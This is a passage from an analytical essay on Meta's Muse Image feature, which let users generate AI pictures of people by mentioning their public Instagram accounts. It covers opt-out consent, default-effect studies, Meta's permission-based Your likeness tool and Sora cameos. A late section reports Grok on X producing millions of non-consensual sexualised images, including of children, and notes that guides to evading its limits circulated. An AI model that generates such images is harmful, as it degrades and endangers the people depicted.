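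Parody is a good reason not to require consent for every depiction of a person, but a much weaker reason to keep the account-mention feature. A satirist who wants to depict a prime minister can use press photos, drawing software or many other image generators, and loses only a few minutes without the feature. The feature was most useful to people who wanted pictures of someone too obscure to appear anywhere except on Instagram.

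## Whether failing to opt out counts as consent

Some depictions of a person, such as political parody, need no permission. For depictions that do, the account-mention feature relied on an opt-out rule. Meta defended the rule by saying that adults with public accounts could easily opt out, Kanchwala reported. Critics did not accept that failing to opt out counted as consent.

Consent usually requires that a person know what is proposed, agree to a specific purpose, choose freely, give some sign of agreement and be able to withdraw it. A patient meets all five conditions if she freely signs up for a knee operation after the surgeon has explained it and can still change her mind in the waiting room. European data-protection law has a similar list. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), a study of website cookie notices, quotes the law's requirement for "a clear affirmative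 act" that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Silence can sometimes signal consent. A committee chair who asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting can take silence as agreement, because everybody heard the question, knows how the chair will read silence, and can easily object. An opt-out rule can work the same way if it meets these three conditions. Meta's point about easy controls addresses only the third.

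### How to opt out

The controls were in Instagram's mobile app. Yona, in *Meta’s Muse AI Has Opted In Your Public Instagram Photos*, noted that the desktop version did not show them. The owner of a public account had to:

1. open the profile page and tap the three lines in the top right corner;
2. scroll down to "Sharing and reuse" and tap it;
3. find the heading "Allow people to reuse your content on Instagram and with AI features at Meta", whose wording varied slightly between published guides;
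4. turn off the switch for Posts, which also covered the profile photo, according to Android Authority;
5. turn off the switch for Reels.

That is about five taps and some scrolling, so Meta's "couple clicks" describes only the final screen. A separate option covered the original audio of reels. According to iGeeksBlog's *Meta’s new Muse Image AI can use your Instagram photos*, users should tap the back button to save the change.

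Owners could also turn off reuse for a single post from its "..." menu. Digital Camera World recommended using this menu to check the main setting, because it offered to "allow reuse" if reuse was already off. Changing posts one by one is manageable for a few sensitive pictures but hardly practical for ten years of them. The remaining option was to make the whole account private and lose its public audience.

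Opinions differed on how hard it was to opt out. Yona called the control "a bit hidden" but "no major chore", while the data-removal company DeleteMe called it buried and unintuitive. Both descriptions are plausible, since the switches were easy to use with instructions but hard to find by chance.

Some people could not find the opt-out switches. On 8 July, MacRumors warned that the switches were still rolling out and might not appear right away. Digital Camera World suggested updating the app and, if that failed, turning off the audio option instead. Meta did not say whether it excluded accounts from the feature while their owners could not yet see the switches. If it included them, those owners had a right to object before they had a way to use it.

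Several users also reported that the switch turned itself back on. Kanchwala describes a screen recording posted on X by a user who called this "diabolical" and said that only making the account private stopped it. Kanchwala cites no confirmation from Meta. The recording could show that Instagram failed to store the setting, that the app displayed it wrongly, or that the user left the page before the change saved.

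Digital Camera World's reporter, by contrast, found her switch still off after she updated the app. But she had restricted reuse before the launch, so her test can't show whether changes made after it always held on other phones. If the fault was real, the people it affected had clearly refused and were exposed anyway.

### Testing the feature against the five conditions

The feature did worst on knowledge. Meta explained the AI use of public posts on an Instagram help page, but most account owners had no reason to look there. Many learned of it from campaigners, actors and news sites, and the number who knew must have grown quickly over the three days. Someone who read the headlines on 9 July and deliberately left the switches on may well have consented, but Meta's system treated that person the same as someone who had not opened Instagram since June.

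The permission was not specific to one purpose either, since each switch, judging by its label, covered both ordinary reuse on Instagram and Meta's AI features. A dancer who wanted other people to remix her reels could not allow that without also allowing AI images made from the same reels. She might have left the switch on because she liked remixes, so no one could infer her view of AI from it. She also could not accept requests from friends while refusing those from strangers.

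Meta has a better case on free choice. People could refuse and keep using Instagram, losing only ordinary reuse of their content by others. Cookie notices often do worse. Utz and colleagues found that visitors commonly accepted cookies because they assumed the website would not work otherwise. But refusing meant a real loss for a musician whose songs spread when other people reuse her reels.

There was no sign of agreement. An untouched switch looks the same whether the owner is willing, indifferent or unaware.

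Owners could withdraw, but only from future images, since existing ones stayed in place.

Meta's controls therefore helped with free choice and withdrawal, the conditions of consent that the feature already met best. Moving the switches to the top of the settings menu would have made refusal easier, but it would not have given owners who had never heard of the feature any more reason to look for them. A message to every eligible account, with a deadline after which silence would count as consent, would have resembled the committee chair's question much more closely.

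### Electronic Frontiers Australia and the charge of dark patterns

Electronic Frontiers Australia accused Meta of using dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their wishes, and in particular the "roach motel", named after a trap that cockroaches enter easily and cannot leave. It cited the automatic inclusion of public accounts, the layered menu, the separate switches for Posts, Reels and audio, and the nearly identical colours for on and off. It also noted that opting out did not remove images already made.

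Meta confirmed that inclusion was automatic. The group overstated the default's reach when it said every public account worldwide was included, since Meta excluded minors and at least some people who had already restricted reuse. But the default did extend beyond the United States, where the release began. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* reports finding the option already on in France.

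Published guides also confirm that reels and photos had separate switches. This is weak evidence of steering, because separate switches let an owner share reels while withholding photos. An additional switch for everything would have kept that option and spared people from overlooking one of the settings.

The complaint about colours has better support. Proton also warned that on and off looked nearly identical at a glance and that people could easily leave one switch on by mistake. Its guide said the button sits on the right when a switch is off, but Yona's told readers to slide the switches left to turn them off. Perhaps one guide was wrong, or the app differed between versions. Either way, the contradiction suggests that ordinary users could confuse the two positions too. Proton sells privacy software and benefits from such warnings, and neither organisation measured how many people made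 the mistake.

The main problem with this design was that people entered without noticing. An account owner who knew about the setting could opt out in about a minute, so "roach motel", the term for a design that is easy to enter and hard to leave, doesn't quite fit. It fits the finished images better, because opting out did not remove them.

The group also called the feature a "purposefully designed breach of privacy". That claim would need evidence, such as internal documents or test results, that Meta chose this layout because it discouraged refusals, and the group's statement offers none. The evidence supports the weaker claim that Meta chose a default likely to include many people who would have refused if asked. How many depends on how often people keep a default they wouldn't have chosen.

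### What studies of defaults found

In *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, Willis explains that proposals for privacy defaults assume people with weak or conflicted preferences will tend to keep the default setting. Willis adds that most consumers oppose online tracking but want many of its benefits, so conflicted preferences are common.

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked 277 members of an online panel, who had just completed a health survey, for permission to contact them about further surveys. They assigned the form of the question at random. When an empty box was marked "Notify me", 48.2% agreed by ticking it, compared with 96.3% who agreed by leaving the box empty when it was marked "Do NOT notify me".

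Those two boxes differ in both wording and default, so the researchers tested the effect of each separately in a second experiment with 235 people. They used yes and no buttons, and some participants had to choose with neither button preselected. Under the "Notify me" wording, 59.9% agreed when refusal was preselected, 88.5% when nothing was, and 89.2% when agreement was. Here the opt-in default moved people away from the answer they gave when they had to choose, while the opt-out default made little difference. Johnson and colleagues warned against applying this result to privacy in general, since people who have just volunteered for one survey are unusually likely to welcome another.

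The result has not held up well. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans after publicly registering their plan. The default made no meaningful difference across both wordings of the question, with 61.1% agreeing under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. The wording mattered much more, as 91.7% agreed when the question said "Notify me" and 28.9% when it said "Do NOT notify me". Some of that gap may come from people who misread the negative version. The default did matter when the same participants answered a hypothetical question about organ donation, with 73.5% agreeing under opt-out and 62.5% under opt-in.

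So a preselected answer has a less reliable effect than the 2002 figures suggest, at least on people who are looking at the question. Participants in these experiments had to get through a page that contained the question. Most Instagram users were not looking at the question, since the switches were in a menu that many people never open, so the failed replication does little to help Meta's case.

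Cookie notices come closer to Instagram's situation, because visitors can often ignore them. Utz and colleagues showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over four months. When nothing was preselected and visitors had to opt in, fewer than 0.1% allowed cookies for all purposes. Visitors were more likely to accept when the notice nudged them to. The researchers concluded that opt-out banners are unlikely to produce meaningful consent.

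Many more people accept when they are asked directly. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) cites an early opt-in rate of "at least 41%" from AppsFlyer, a company that measures mobile advertising. AppsFlyer's customers wanted a high number, and the figure covers only people whose apps asked, which many apps did not do. In the sample used by *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), 50.8% of the apps contained the software needed to read the iPhone's advertising identifier, but only 24.7% declared the permission that the new rule required.

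### An illustration with one million accounts

Suppose one million adults have public accounts. Let *p* be the share who would opt in if the default left them out, and *q* the share who would opt out if the default included them. An opt-in rule then includes 1,000,000 × *p* accounts, and an opt-out rule includes 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*).

The table uses rates from the studies. It is an illustration, not an estimate for Instagram, because nobody in those studies was deciding whether strangers could make pictures of them.

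| Source of the rates | Included under opt-in | Included under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, first experiment | 482,000 | 963,000 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Notify me" wording only | 886,000 | 931,000 |
| AppsFlyer's rate for app tracking, from *Before and after GDPR* | 410,000 | No figure |
| Utz and colleagues, cookies for all purposes | Fewer than 1,000 | No figure |

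The two rules differ by 1,000,000 × (1 − *p* − *q*) accounts, the number of people who would do nothing under either rule. With the rates from Johnson and colleagues' first experiment, that is 481,000 accounts. The company decides for all of them when it picks the default, and their silence can't show that they agree with its decision.

The opt-in rates in the table vary widely partly because the studies asked in different ways. If Meta had put an opt-in switch in the same menu and told nobody, its rate would probably have been near the bottom of the table. A full-screen question might have produced a rate similar to that for app tracking, or lower, since a face is more personal than an advertising identifier.

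### The case for opt-out

Low participation would have been a serious problem for this feature, because it was useful only if the people someone wanted to include were available. If 41% of accounts had opted in, a user making an invitation that showed four friends would find all four available about 3% of the time (0.41⁴ ≈ 0.03), assuming the friends had decided independently. With 96.3% of accounts included, all four would be available about 86% of the time. Friends influence one another, so the true gap would be smaller, but a user whose first few requests failed might well give up on the feature. Some services that people would come to like may never get started under an opt-in rule.

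Inertia also keeps people from opting in. In Johnson and colleagues' second experiment, participation was almost 30 percentage points lower with an opt-in default than with no default. A low opt-in rate therefore doesn't prove that most people object.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose activist Thorin Klosowski wanted account mentions to be opt-in, has made the same point about another Instagram feature. Neowin's *EFF slams Meta for killing Instagram encrypted chats and blaming users* reports that Meta ended optional encrypted chats because very few people used them. The foundation replied that this was unsurprising for an optional feature that took four steps to turn on. If that is right, a low opt-in rate for account mentions would have been poor evidence that people disliked them. But the argument also weakens Meta's defence, because if four steps deter most people from turning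 on a feature they want, few will make five taps to refuse account mentions, especially if they have never heard of them.

Constant requests for permission have a drawback too. Utz and colleagues describe people so tired of cookie notices that they click whatever makes the notice go away. If Instagram asked about every new feature, its users might soon do the same, and tapping "agree" would then be little better evidence of consent than failing to opt out.

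These are good reasons to doubt that opt-in measures people's wishes accurately. But they don't turn silence into consent, and wrongly including someone can do more harm than wrongly leaving her out. Under an opt-in rule, a willing person misses some friends' invitations until she turns the feature on, while under an opt-out rule, an unwilling person who hasn't turned it off may appear in a stranger's picture that she can't delete. Even if nine in ten account owners who stayed silent were willing, opt-out would do more harm than good if a wrongful inclusion was more than nine times as bad as a wrongful exclusion.

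Meta could have avoided both kinds of inertia by asking every eligible owner a single yes-or-no question about AI images, with neither answer preselected. Anyone who closed the app without answering would have stayed out until they chose. The answers would have shown how many people wanted to take part. The wording would have needed care, though, since Chandrashekar and colleagues shifted agreement by more than 60 percentage points by rephrasing their question.

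## Notice, deletion and permission in Meta's two designs

Asking people for a yes or no would have settled who took part in the account-mention feature, but those who said yes still wouldn't have known what images others would make of them. Suppose a woman agrees so that her friends can put her on birthday invitations, and a former colleague then makes a picture of her asleep at her desk. She would probably object if she knew about the picture. Until she does, she has no reason to withdraw her consent and can't report the picture through Meta's reporting tool.

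### Why notice matters

Android Authority called the lack of notice to account owners an odd limitation. It looks odder beside Meta's rules for Vibes, its feed of short AI-generated videos. Meta notifies a video's author when someone remixes it and shares the result, but it did not notify people when a stranger used their face through an account mention.

Notice can also prevent some images from being made. The former colleague may reconsider if he knows that the woman will see the image. This deterrent matters most for people acting on a whim.

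Meta did not explain its decision, but there are reasonable arguments against alerting people to every image. If a friend was designing an invitation to a surprise party, an alert to the guest of honour would spoil the surprise. A harasser could use alerts to deliver abusive pictures straight to a victim. Famous people would receive too many alerts to read. If one in 10,000 of an actor's ten million followers made a picture of the actor, the actor would get 1,000 alerts each day.

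These arguments are about the form of notice, and Meta could have addressed them while still informing people. A private page listing every image would have spared the actor the alerts, and it could have hidden each picture until the person chose to look. The surprise party is a harder case, but Meta could have delayed the notice by a few days.

### Images that already existed

Opting out left existing images in place, and Android Authority reported that making the whole account private did not remove them either.

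In its 10 July update, Meta did not mention the images people had already made with account mentions or promise to tell anyone who appeared in one. The withdrawal stopped people from making more of these images, but someone whose face a stranger had used on 8 July had no new way to find or remove that picture.

Meta could probably have done more. Each request contained the username of the account it drew on, so if Meta kept the requests, it could have searched them and shown each owner the resulting pictures. Owners could then have chosen which ones to delete. Deleting everything would have been cruder, because some of the pictures were presumably invitations and jokes that the people in them liked.

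Even then, Meta could only have deleted the copies on its own systems. It had advertised Muse Image as a way to make pictures that users could download and share anywhere, and it cannot delete a file from a stranger's phone. For downloaded copies, a warning before the image was made would have helped more than a right to delete it afterwards.

### What Content Seal can and cannot do

Meta adds an invisible watermark called Content Seal, which software can detect, to images that Muse Image makes in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website. Pictures made through account mentions should therefore carry it. Meta says the watermark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, but gave no test results with that statement. The company also released a preview of a tool that checks an image for the watermark.

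This helps someone who already has a suspicious picture. If a photo circulates of a café owner apparently serving food from a filthy kitchen, she can run it through the tool. A positive result would be good evidence that the scene came from Meta's AI. She would learn much less from a negative result, because the picture might come from another company's generator.

But the owner needs a copy of the picture before she can check it, so Content Seal can't alert her that the picture exists. Meta describes the tool as a way to check whether an image came from its AI, not to find out who requested it or whose face is in it. The watermark also doesn't stop anyone from making the picture, since Muse Image applies it whether or not the person shown would have agreed. Watermarks can help companies meet the European Union's labelling duties, but those duties mainly concern whether viewers know that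 an image is artificial.

An invisible mark also doesn't help viewers who don't think to check for it. At launch, OpenAI put a visible watermark on every video from its Sora app, as well as hidden signals, according to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Meta says it labels AI-generated images made with its own products, but a label shown in an app may not appear when the file is shared elsewhere.

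### How Your likeness works

Meta has another tool for putting real people into AI images, called Your likeness, which requires permission first. People use it in the Meta AI and Vibes apps, and Meta explains it in the help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*.

A person who wants to take part first takes a photo of herself in the app. She can add three more photos to improve the results and record her voice for use in videos. She then chooses who may use her likeness:

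- "Only me" keeps it to herself.
- "Followers I approve" lets her pick individuals, who must already follow her and be followed by her.
- "Followers I follow back" covers everybody with whom she has that mutual connection.
- "Everyone" covers anyone on the Meta AI or Vibes app.

Some users see fewer choices, depending on their age and country. A person can change the setting at any time, and people she unfollows or blocks can't make new images of her.

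Someone who lacks permission can ask for it. The app shows users a list of their friends on Meta AI, Vibes and Instagram, with a button to send a request. Meta notifies the friend, invites a friend who has neither app to download one, and asks a friend who has not enrolled to enroll. Requests can therefore bring Meta new users as well as consent. A friend who ignores the request has not given permission.

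Once the friend has agreed, the user types @ and the friend's username in a prompt. One image can include up to two people, counting the user.

Meta promises on its help page to notify people when someone uses their likeness. Under "Media that includes me", they can also see and delete vibes and unposted drafts that show them. Meta tells the maker when someone deletes a public vibe but not when they delete a draft. This could matter to someone who is afraid of the maker and may therefore hesitate to delete a public vibe.

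### Whether Your likeness came first

Meta does not appear to have announced a launch date for Your likeness, and the help page doesn't give one. The available evidence suggests the tool existed before July 2026.

Meta had long offered ways for people to make AI pictures of themselves. Android Central's *Meta's 'Imagine Me' AI lets users reinvent themselves across all apps* describes a feature that used three selfies from different angles and could show the user as a gladiator or on the moon. A later version in the Meta AI app also used photos that people took for the purpose. Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*, last updated around the summer of 2025, says that Meta AI makes such images only when the user asks and that turning the feature off deletes the photos. The page covers images of oneself and has no settings for sharing a likeness with others.

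Vibes followed in September 2025, when Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) presented it as part of the Meta AI app. By February 2026 the company was testing a separate Vibes app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026). The best evidence about adding other people to an image is a copy of Meta's general help page on generating images, stored on 25 May 2026, six weeks before Muse Image launched. It already described adding others. The page doesn't mention Your likeness, so the copy doesn't show whether all four audiences existed by then, but Your likeness is the only way of adding other people that Meta's current help pages describe.

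If so, Meta already had a way to ask people for permission when it launched the account-mention feature without one. The opt-out rule would then be better explained by the number of faces available than by technical difficulty. Few people had enrolled, while a very large number had public Instagram accounts, so the new feature could offer far more faces from its first day.

Both tools also required the user to type @ and a username in the Meta AI app. If they ran side by side in July, a person could have chosen "Only me" in Your likeness and still been available through Instagram, where a different menu controlled reuse. Meta did not say which setting would have taken priority.

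### One café owner, two designs

Suppose a woman runs a café and posts pictures of herself, her staff, her regulars and her cakes on its public Instagram account. A man she has never met had a bad coffee there and wants a picture of her scowling at a customer, and Meta's content filters allow the request.

With the account-mention feature, a user could type a café's Instagram username and describe a scene. Unless the café's owner had already turned off reuse, Meta AI would use photos from the account to generate a picture, which the user could save and post in a neighbourhood group. The owner might hear about it from a customer a week later, or never. Opting out at that point would prevent further pictures of this kind but would not remove the existing one.

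With Your likeness, the result depends on whether she has enrolled and which setting she has chosen. If she has never enrolled, Meta has no likeness of her for him to use, even if her account is public. The app offers requests for friends, so he probably can't ask her. If she has enrolled and chosen "Followers I approve", he needs a mutual connection and her specific approval. He can make the picture without asking only if she has chosen "Everyone", or has chosen "Followers I follow back" and they already follow each other.

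| | Account-mention feature | Your likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The stranger, by typing the café's username | The owner, by enrolling her face and choosing an audience |
| Whose photos the system uses | Photos from the café's public account | Photos that the owner supplied for this purpose |
| Who is told | Nobody besides the stranger | The owner, at least when he posts a vibe that shows her |
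| Who can delete the result | Meta described no way for the owner to delete it, though she could report it | The owner can delete vibes and drafts in Meta's apps, but not copies saved elsewhere |
| What happens to bystanders | Photos of staff and customers could become part of the request without their agreement | The owner's own photos need not show anyone else |

The biggest difference is the default, since the first design was opt-out and the second is opt-in.

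Your likeness is also better for bystanders, because the photo a user takes for it only has to show her own face. A barista who appears in half of a café's posts would have to enrol separately before anyone could use the tool to put him in a picture.

### Where the permission design is weak

"Everyone" is the weakest of the four choices. If the café owner picked it because she liked the idea of customers making funny videos with her in them, she would also be agreeing to pictures made by strangers for purposes she can't foresee. She would have given real consent, unlike someone who left the Instagram switch untouched, but it would be very broad. She would depend almost entirely on notice and deletion to correct the results.

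"Followers I follow back" can also include more people than it seems to. Many small businesses follow customers back out of courtesy, so an owner may have hundreds of mutual connections. Following someone to see their holiday pictures is weak evidence of trusting them to use one's face.

Meta's promise of notice varies within its help page. In one passage, Meta says it will notify people if someone uses their likeness. In others, it promises a notification when someone posts a vibe that includes them, or creates and posts one. The difference matters for still pictures because users can post only videos to the Vibes feed and must animate an image before posting it. If notice depends on posting, the man could make a still picture of the owner, save it and send it to his friends without triggering an alert. She might find it if she looked through the drafts in "Media that includes me", but Meta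 doesn't say whether every still picture appears there.

Deletion is also incomplete. A person who deletes her likeness removes the photo and voice recording she made when she enrolled, but vibes that include her stay visible until she deletes them separately. Users can also save a posted remix to a device or share it to their other profiles, and Meta doesn't claim that deleting the vibe removes those copies.

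Remixing may widen the audience further. Posted vibes are public, and others can change the picture, animation or sound. Meta blocks remixes of vibes a person makes of herself if her setting is "Only me". This implies that such vibes can be remixed under any other setting, and the remixing instructions don't say whether the remixer must belong to the audience she chose. A stranger could therefore alter a video that someone posted of herself, even if she had approved only two close friends.

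Finally, "Your likeness" controls only one way of making a picture. Meta AI also accepts uploaded images, so the man could upload a screenshot of the café's Instagram page and ask for an edit. The owner's permission settings would not apply, and she would not be notified. Whether he succeeded would depend on Meta's filters.

### Sora's cameos

OpenAI had tried a similar design in Sora, the AI video app it released on 30 September 2025. Users could record their likeness, which OpenAI called a cameo and later a character, and let friends put it in videos. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that the app notified people when someone used their cameo and let them approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI also promised that people could always see videos that included them, even other users' drafts, and could withdraw access at any time.

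OpenAI's permission settings for cameos were nearly the same as Meta's. When OpenAI extended cameos to pets and invented characters, the choices included "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" and "Everyone", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*.

Sora is no longer available to compare with Meta's tool because OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the version that developers could build into their own products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's wish to focus its work and to the large amount of computing power Sora used. The closure is therefore poor evidence that people disliked having to ask permission.

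In Sora's early weeks, users chose who could use their faces, but 9to5Mac reported that they had almost no control over what those people made. After abusive deepfakes drew criticism, OpenAI let users set limits on content. They could, for example, keep their likeness out of political videos or ban particular words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*. Meta's help page for Your likeness describes no comparable choice, so a café owner who allows her followers to use her face can't tell the app to refuse pictures of her scowling at customers.

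## Whether content filters can stand in for consent

In both of Meta's designs, the café owner's last protection against a harmful image was Meta's content filter, the software that blocks forbidden requests and results. If the protections Meta described to Axios worked well against violent, sexual or defamatory images, perhaps it mattered less that nobody had asked for her consent.

### What filters and reports could catch

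Defamation is harder to filter than Meta's other two categories. Software can check a picture for blood or nudity, but whether a picture is defamatory depends on facts outside it. A picture of rats in the café's kitchen is a damaging lie if the kitchen is clean and close to the truth if it isn't, and the picture alone doesn't show which. Some harmful pictures also fall outside all three categories. A woman might tell a man to leave her alone, and he might then send her a picture of the two of them getting married. The picture would frighten her, though it would contain no violence, nudity or false accusation.

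Meta relied on people to report images that the filters missed. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a ruling by the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, explains how the company treats reports about posts. Meta removes some sexualised fakes no matter who reports them. For intimate images, it looks for a sign that the person shown did not consent, such as her own report or a vengeful caption. If a manipulated image is unwanted but not plainly insulting, Meta relies on a report from the person shown.

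An account owner who did not know about a picture could not report it. These rules are for posts, so they do little about a picture that its maker sends to friends by text message.

Reports can also go unreviewed. The board's case concerned a sexualised video on Instagram, reportedly made with AI, that impersonated a woman. Meta's system flagged it the next day, two users reported it and one appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the board took up the case. Meta then decided that the video broke no rule, but said it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself. She had already closed her account. The board overturned the decision. It said Meta should treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as non-consensual by default and let trusted friends report on a victim's behalf. The video dates from September 2025, long before Muse Image, and one case can't show how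 often reports fail.

The European Commission has raised a similar problem with scams. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it says that Meta did too little about fraudulent advertisements, including some that used AI to impersonate public figures, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The finding is provisional, and Meta can still reply. The Commission did not connect the advertisements with Muse Image.

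### Evidence from the three days

Two reporters' tests are the most direct evidence of what the account-mention feature produced. Digital Camera World's reporter got a convincing likeness of a real person. A CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026). Both requests were harmless, so neither test shows how the filters handled a forbidden one. Meta gave no figures for refused requests or reported images in its public statements.

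Nobody appears to have publicly traced an abusive image to the feature either. The Identity Theft Resource Center says that guardrails on AI images often fall short, but names no case involving Muse Image. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry titled *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns*. It notes no reports of direct physical harm and classes the feature as an incident because it infringed people's rights. A later entry, *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash*, treats the backlash as proof that harm occurred, although a backlash shows only that people objected. Both entries are AI-written summaries of news reports and add little to them.

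This silence is weak evidence that the feature was safe because, as TechSpot pointed out, people could not know how many images others were making of them. Even a victim who found a picture and detected Meta's watermark in it could not have told whether its maker had mentioned her account or uploaded a screenshot. Neither the harm nor the filters' success has been proven.

### The pirate and the perfect filter

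Critics mixed two objections. The first was that the feature would lead to harms such as impersonation, scams, harassment and sexual images. The second was that using someone's face without permission wrongs that person even if the picture hurts nobody. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen raised the second objection in complaining that people would find "their face has become raw material for someone else's AI experiment".

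If Meta had a perfect filter that stopped every picture that would deceive, humiliate or frighten anyone, it would have fully answered the first objection. The filter would also have rightly allowed the pirate picture, which was a harmless joke. But the reporter's colleague did not know about the picture until someone told her, so she had no chance to refuse. Similarly, someone whose coworker borrows her bicycle over lunch without asking and returns it undamaged has lost nothing, but she may reasonably feel that the decision to lend it was hers.

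People have long made harmless pictures of one another without asking, though. Colleagues draw one another as pirates on leaving cards, and children draw their teachers. Drawing someone's face also doesn't deprive them of it, as borrowing their bicycle would. If the permission objection implies that the leaving card is wrong, the objection is flawed.

This reply defeats the broad claim that every depiction needs permission, but it is weaker against a narrower claim about Meta. Someone who draws a leaving card usually knows the subject, and the subject gets to see the card. Meta offered account owners' faces to strangers, supplied the photos and didn't tell the owners. The reporter may therefore have done nothing wrong by turning a colleague into a pirate, while Meta was still wrong to offer her face to anyone who typed her username. The colleague lost the chance to decide who could use her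 face. People will disagree about how much that matters when nothing bad follows, and someone who would have laughed at the pirate lost very little.

No filter is perfect in practice, so a permission rule also helps with the first objection. The man could not have used Your likeness to make the wedding picture unless the woman had let him use her face. Permission stops some harmful pictures that no list of forbidden content would catch, but filters are still needed because a friend she had approved could misuse her face.

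### Grok on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows how much weak filters can let through. Users can give it public requests through its account on the social network X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering real photos. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that users could edit a picture already on X and share the result there. Many users had Grok undress people in other users' photos or put them in sexual poses. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

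Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit research group, took a random sample and scaled up the result. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025), a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, had already examined images from the days around the feature's release.

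| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | About 65% of 4.6 million, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

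The last two results differ partly because the center also counted men and children. Its broad definition included people in swimwear. According to a summary on Particle.news, the center did not examine the original photos or determine whether anyone had consented, so the 3 million may include invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin assessed consent more directly by reading the requests. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

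The center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 (101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million). Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling for 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the sample supports.

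Even a filter that caught 99% of the 1.8 million images that Conger and colleagues estimated would have let 18,000 through.

X first limited image creation to paying users, on 8 or 9 January. This greatly reduced the number of images, but a paywall does not limit what paying users can make. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok's account on X from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, while guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly.

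### What regulators did about Grok

Malaysia and other countries banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

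The DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* describes a letter that more than two dozen other attorneys general joined. They wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, delete the existing ones and act against users who had made illegal content. They also wanted every X user to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content. That last demand concerns permission, so these officials asked for more than better filters even where the harm was plain.

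The main cases are still open. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's changes a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The same article says Britain's Information Commissioner had also opened an investigation. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the steps that followed, including a plan for Ofcom's researchers to test X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to focus on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

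The European Commission had not decided its own case against X by 3 December, in the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. X must assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of its three reports so far mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that releasing the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the lawsuit. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked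 hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had since tightened them. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If the states win, companies may have to be more careful about assurances like the one Meta gave Axios.

### Where the comparison with Meta stops

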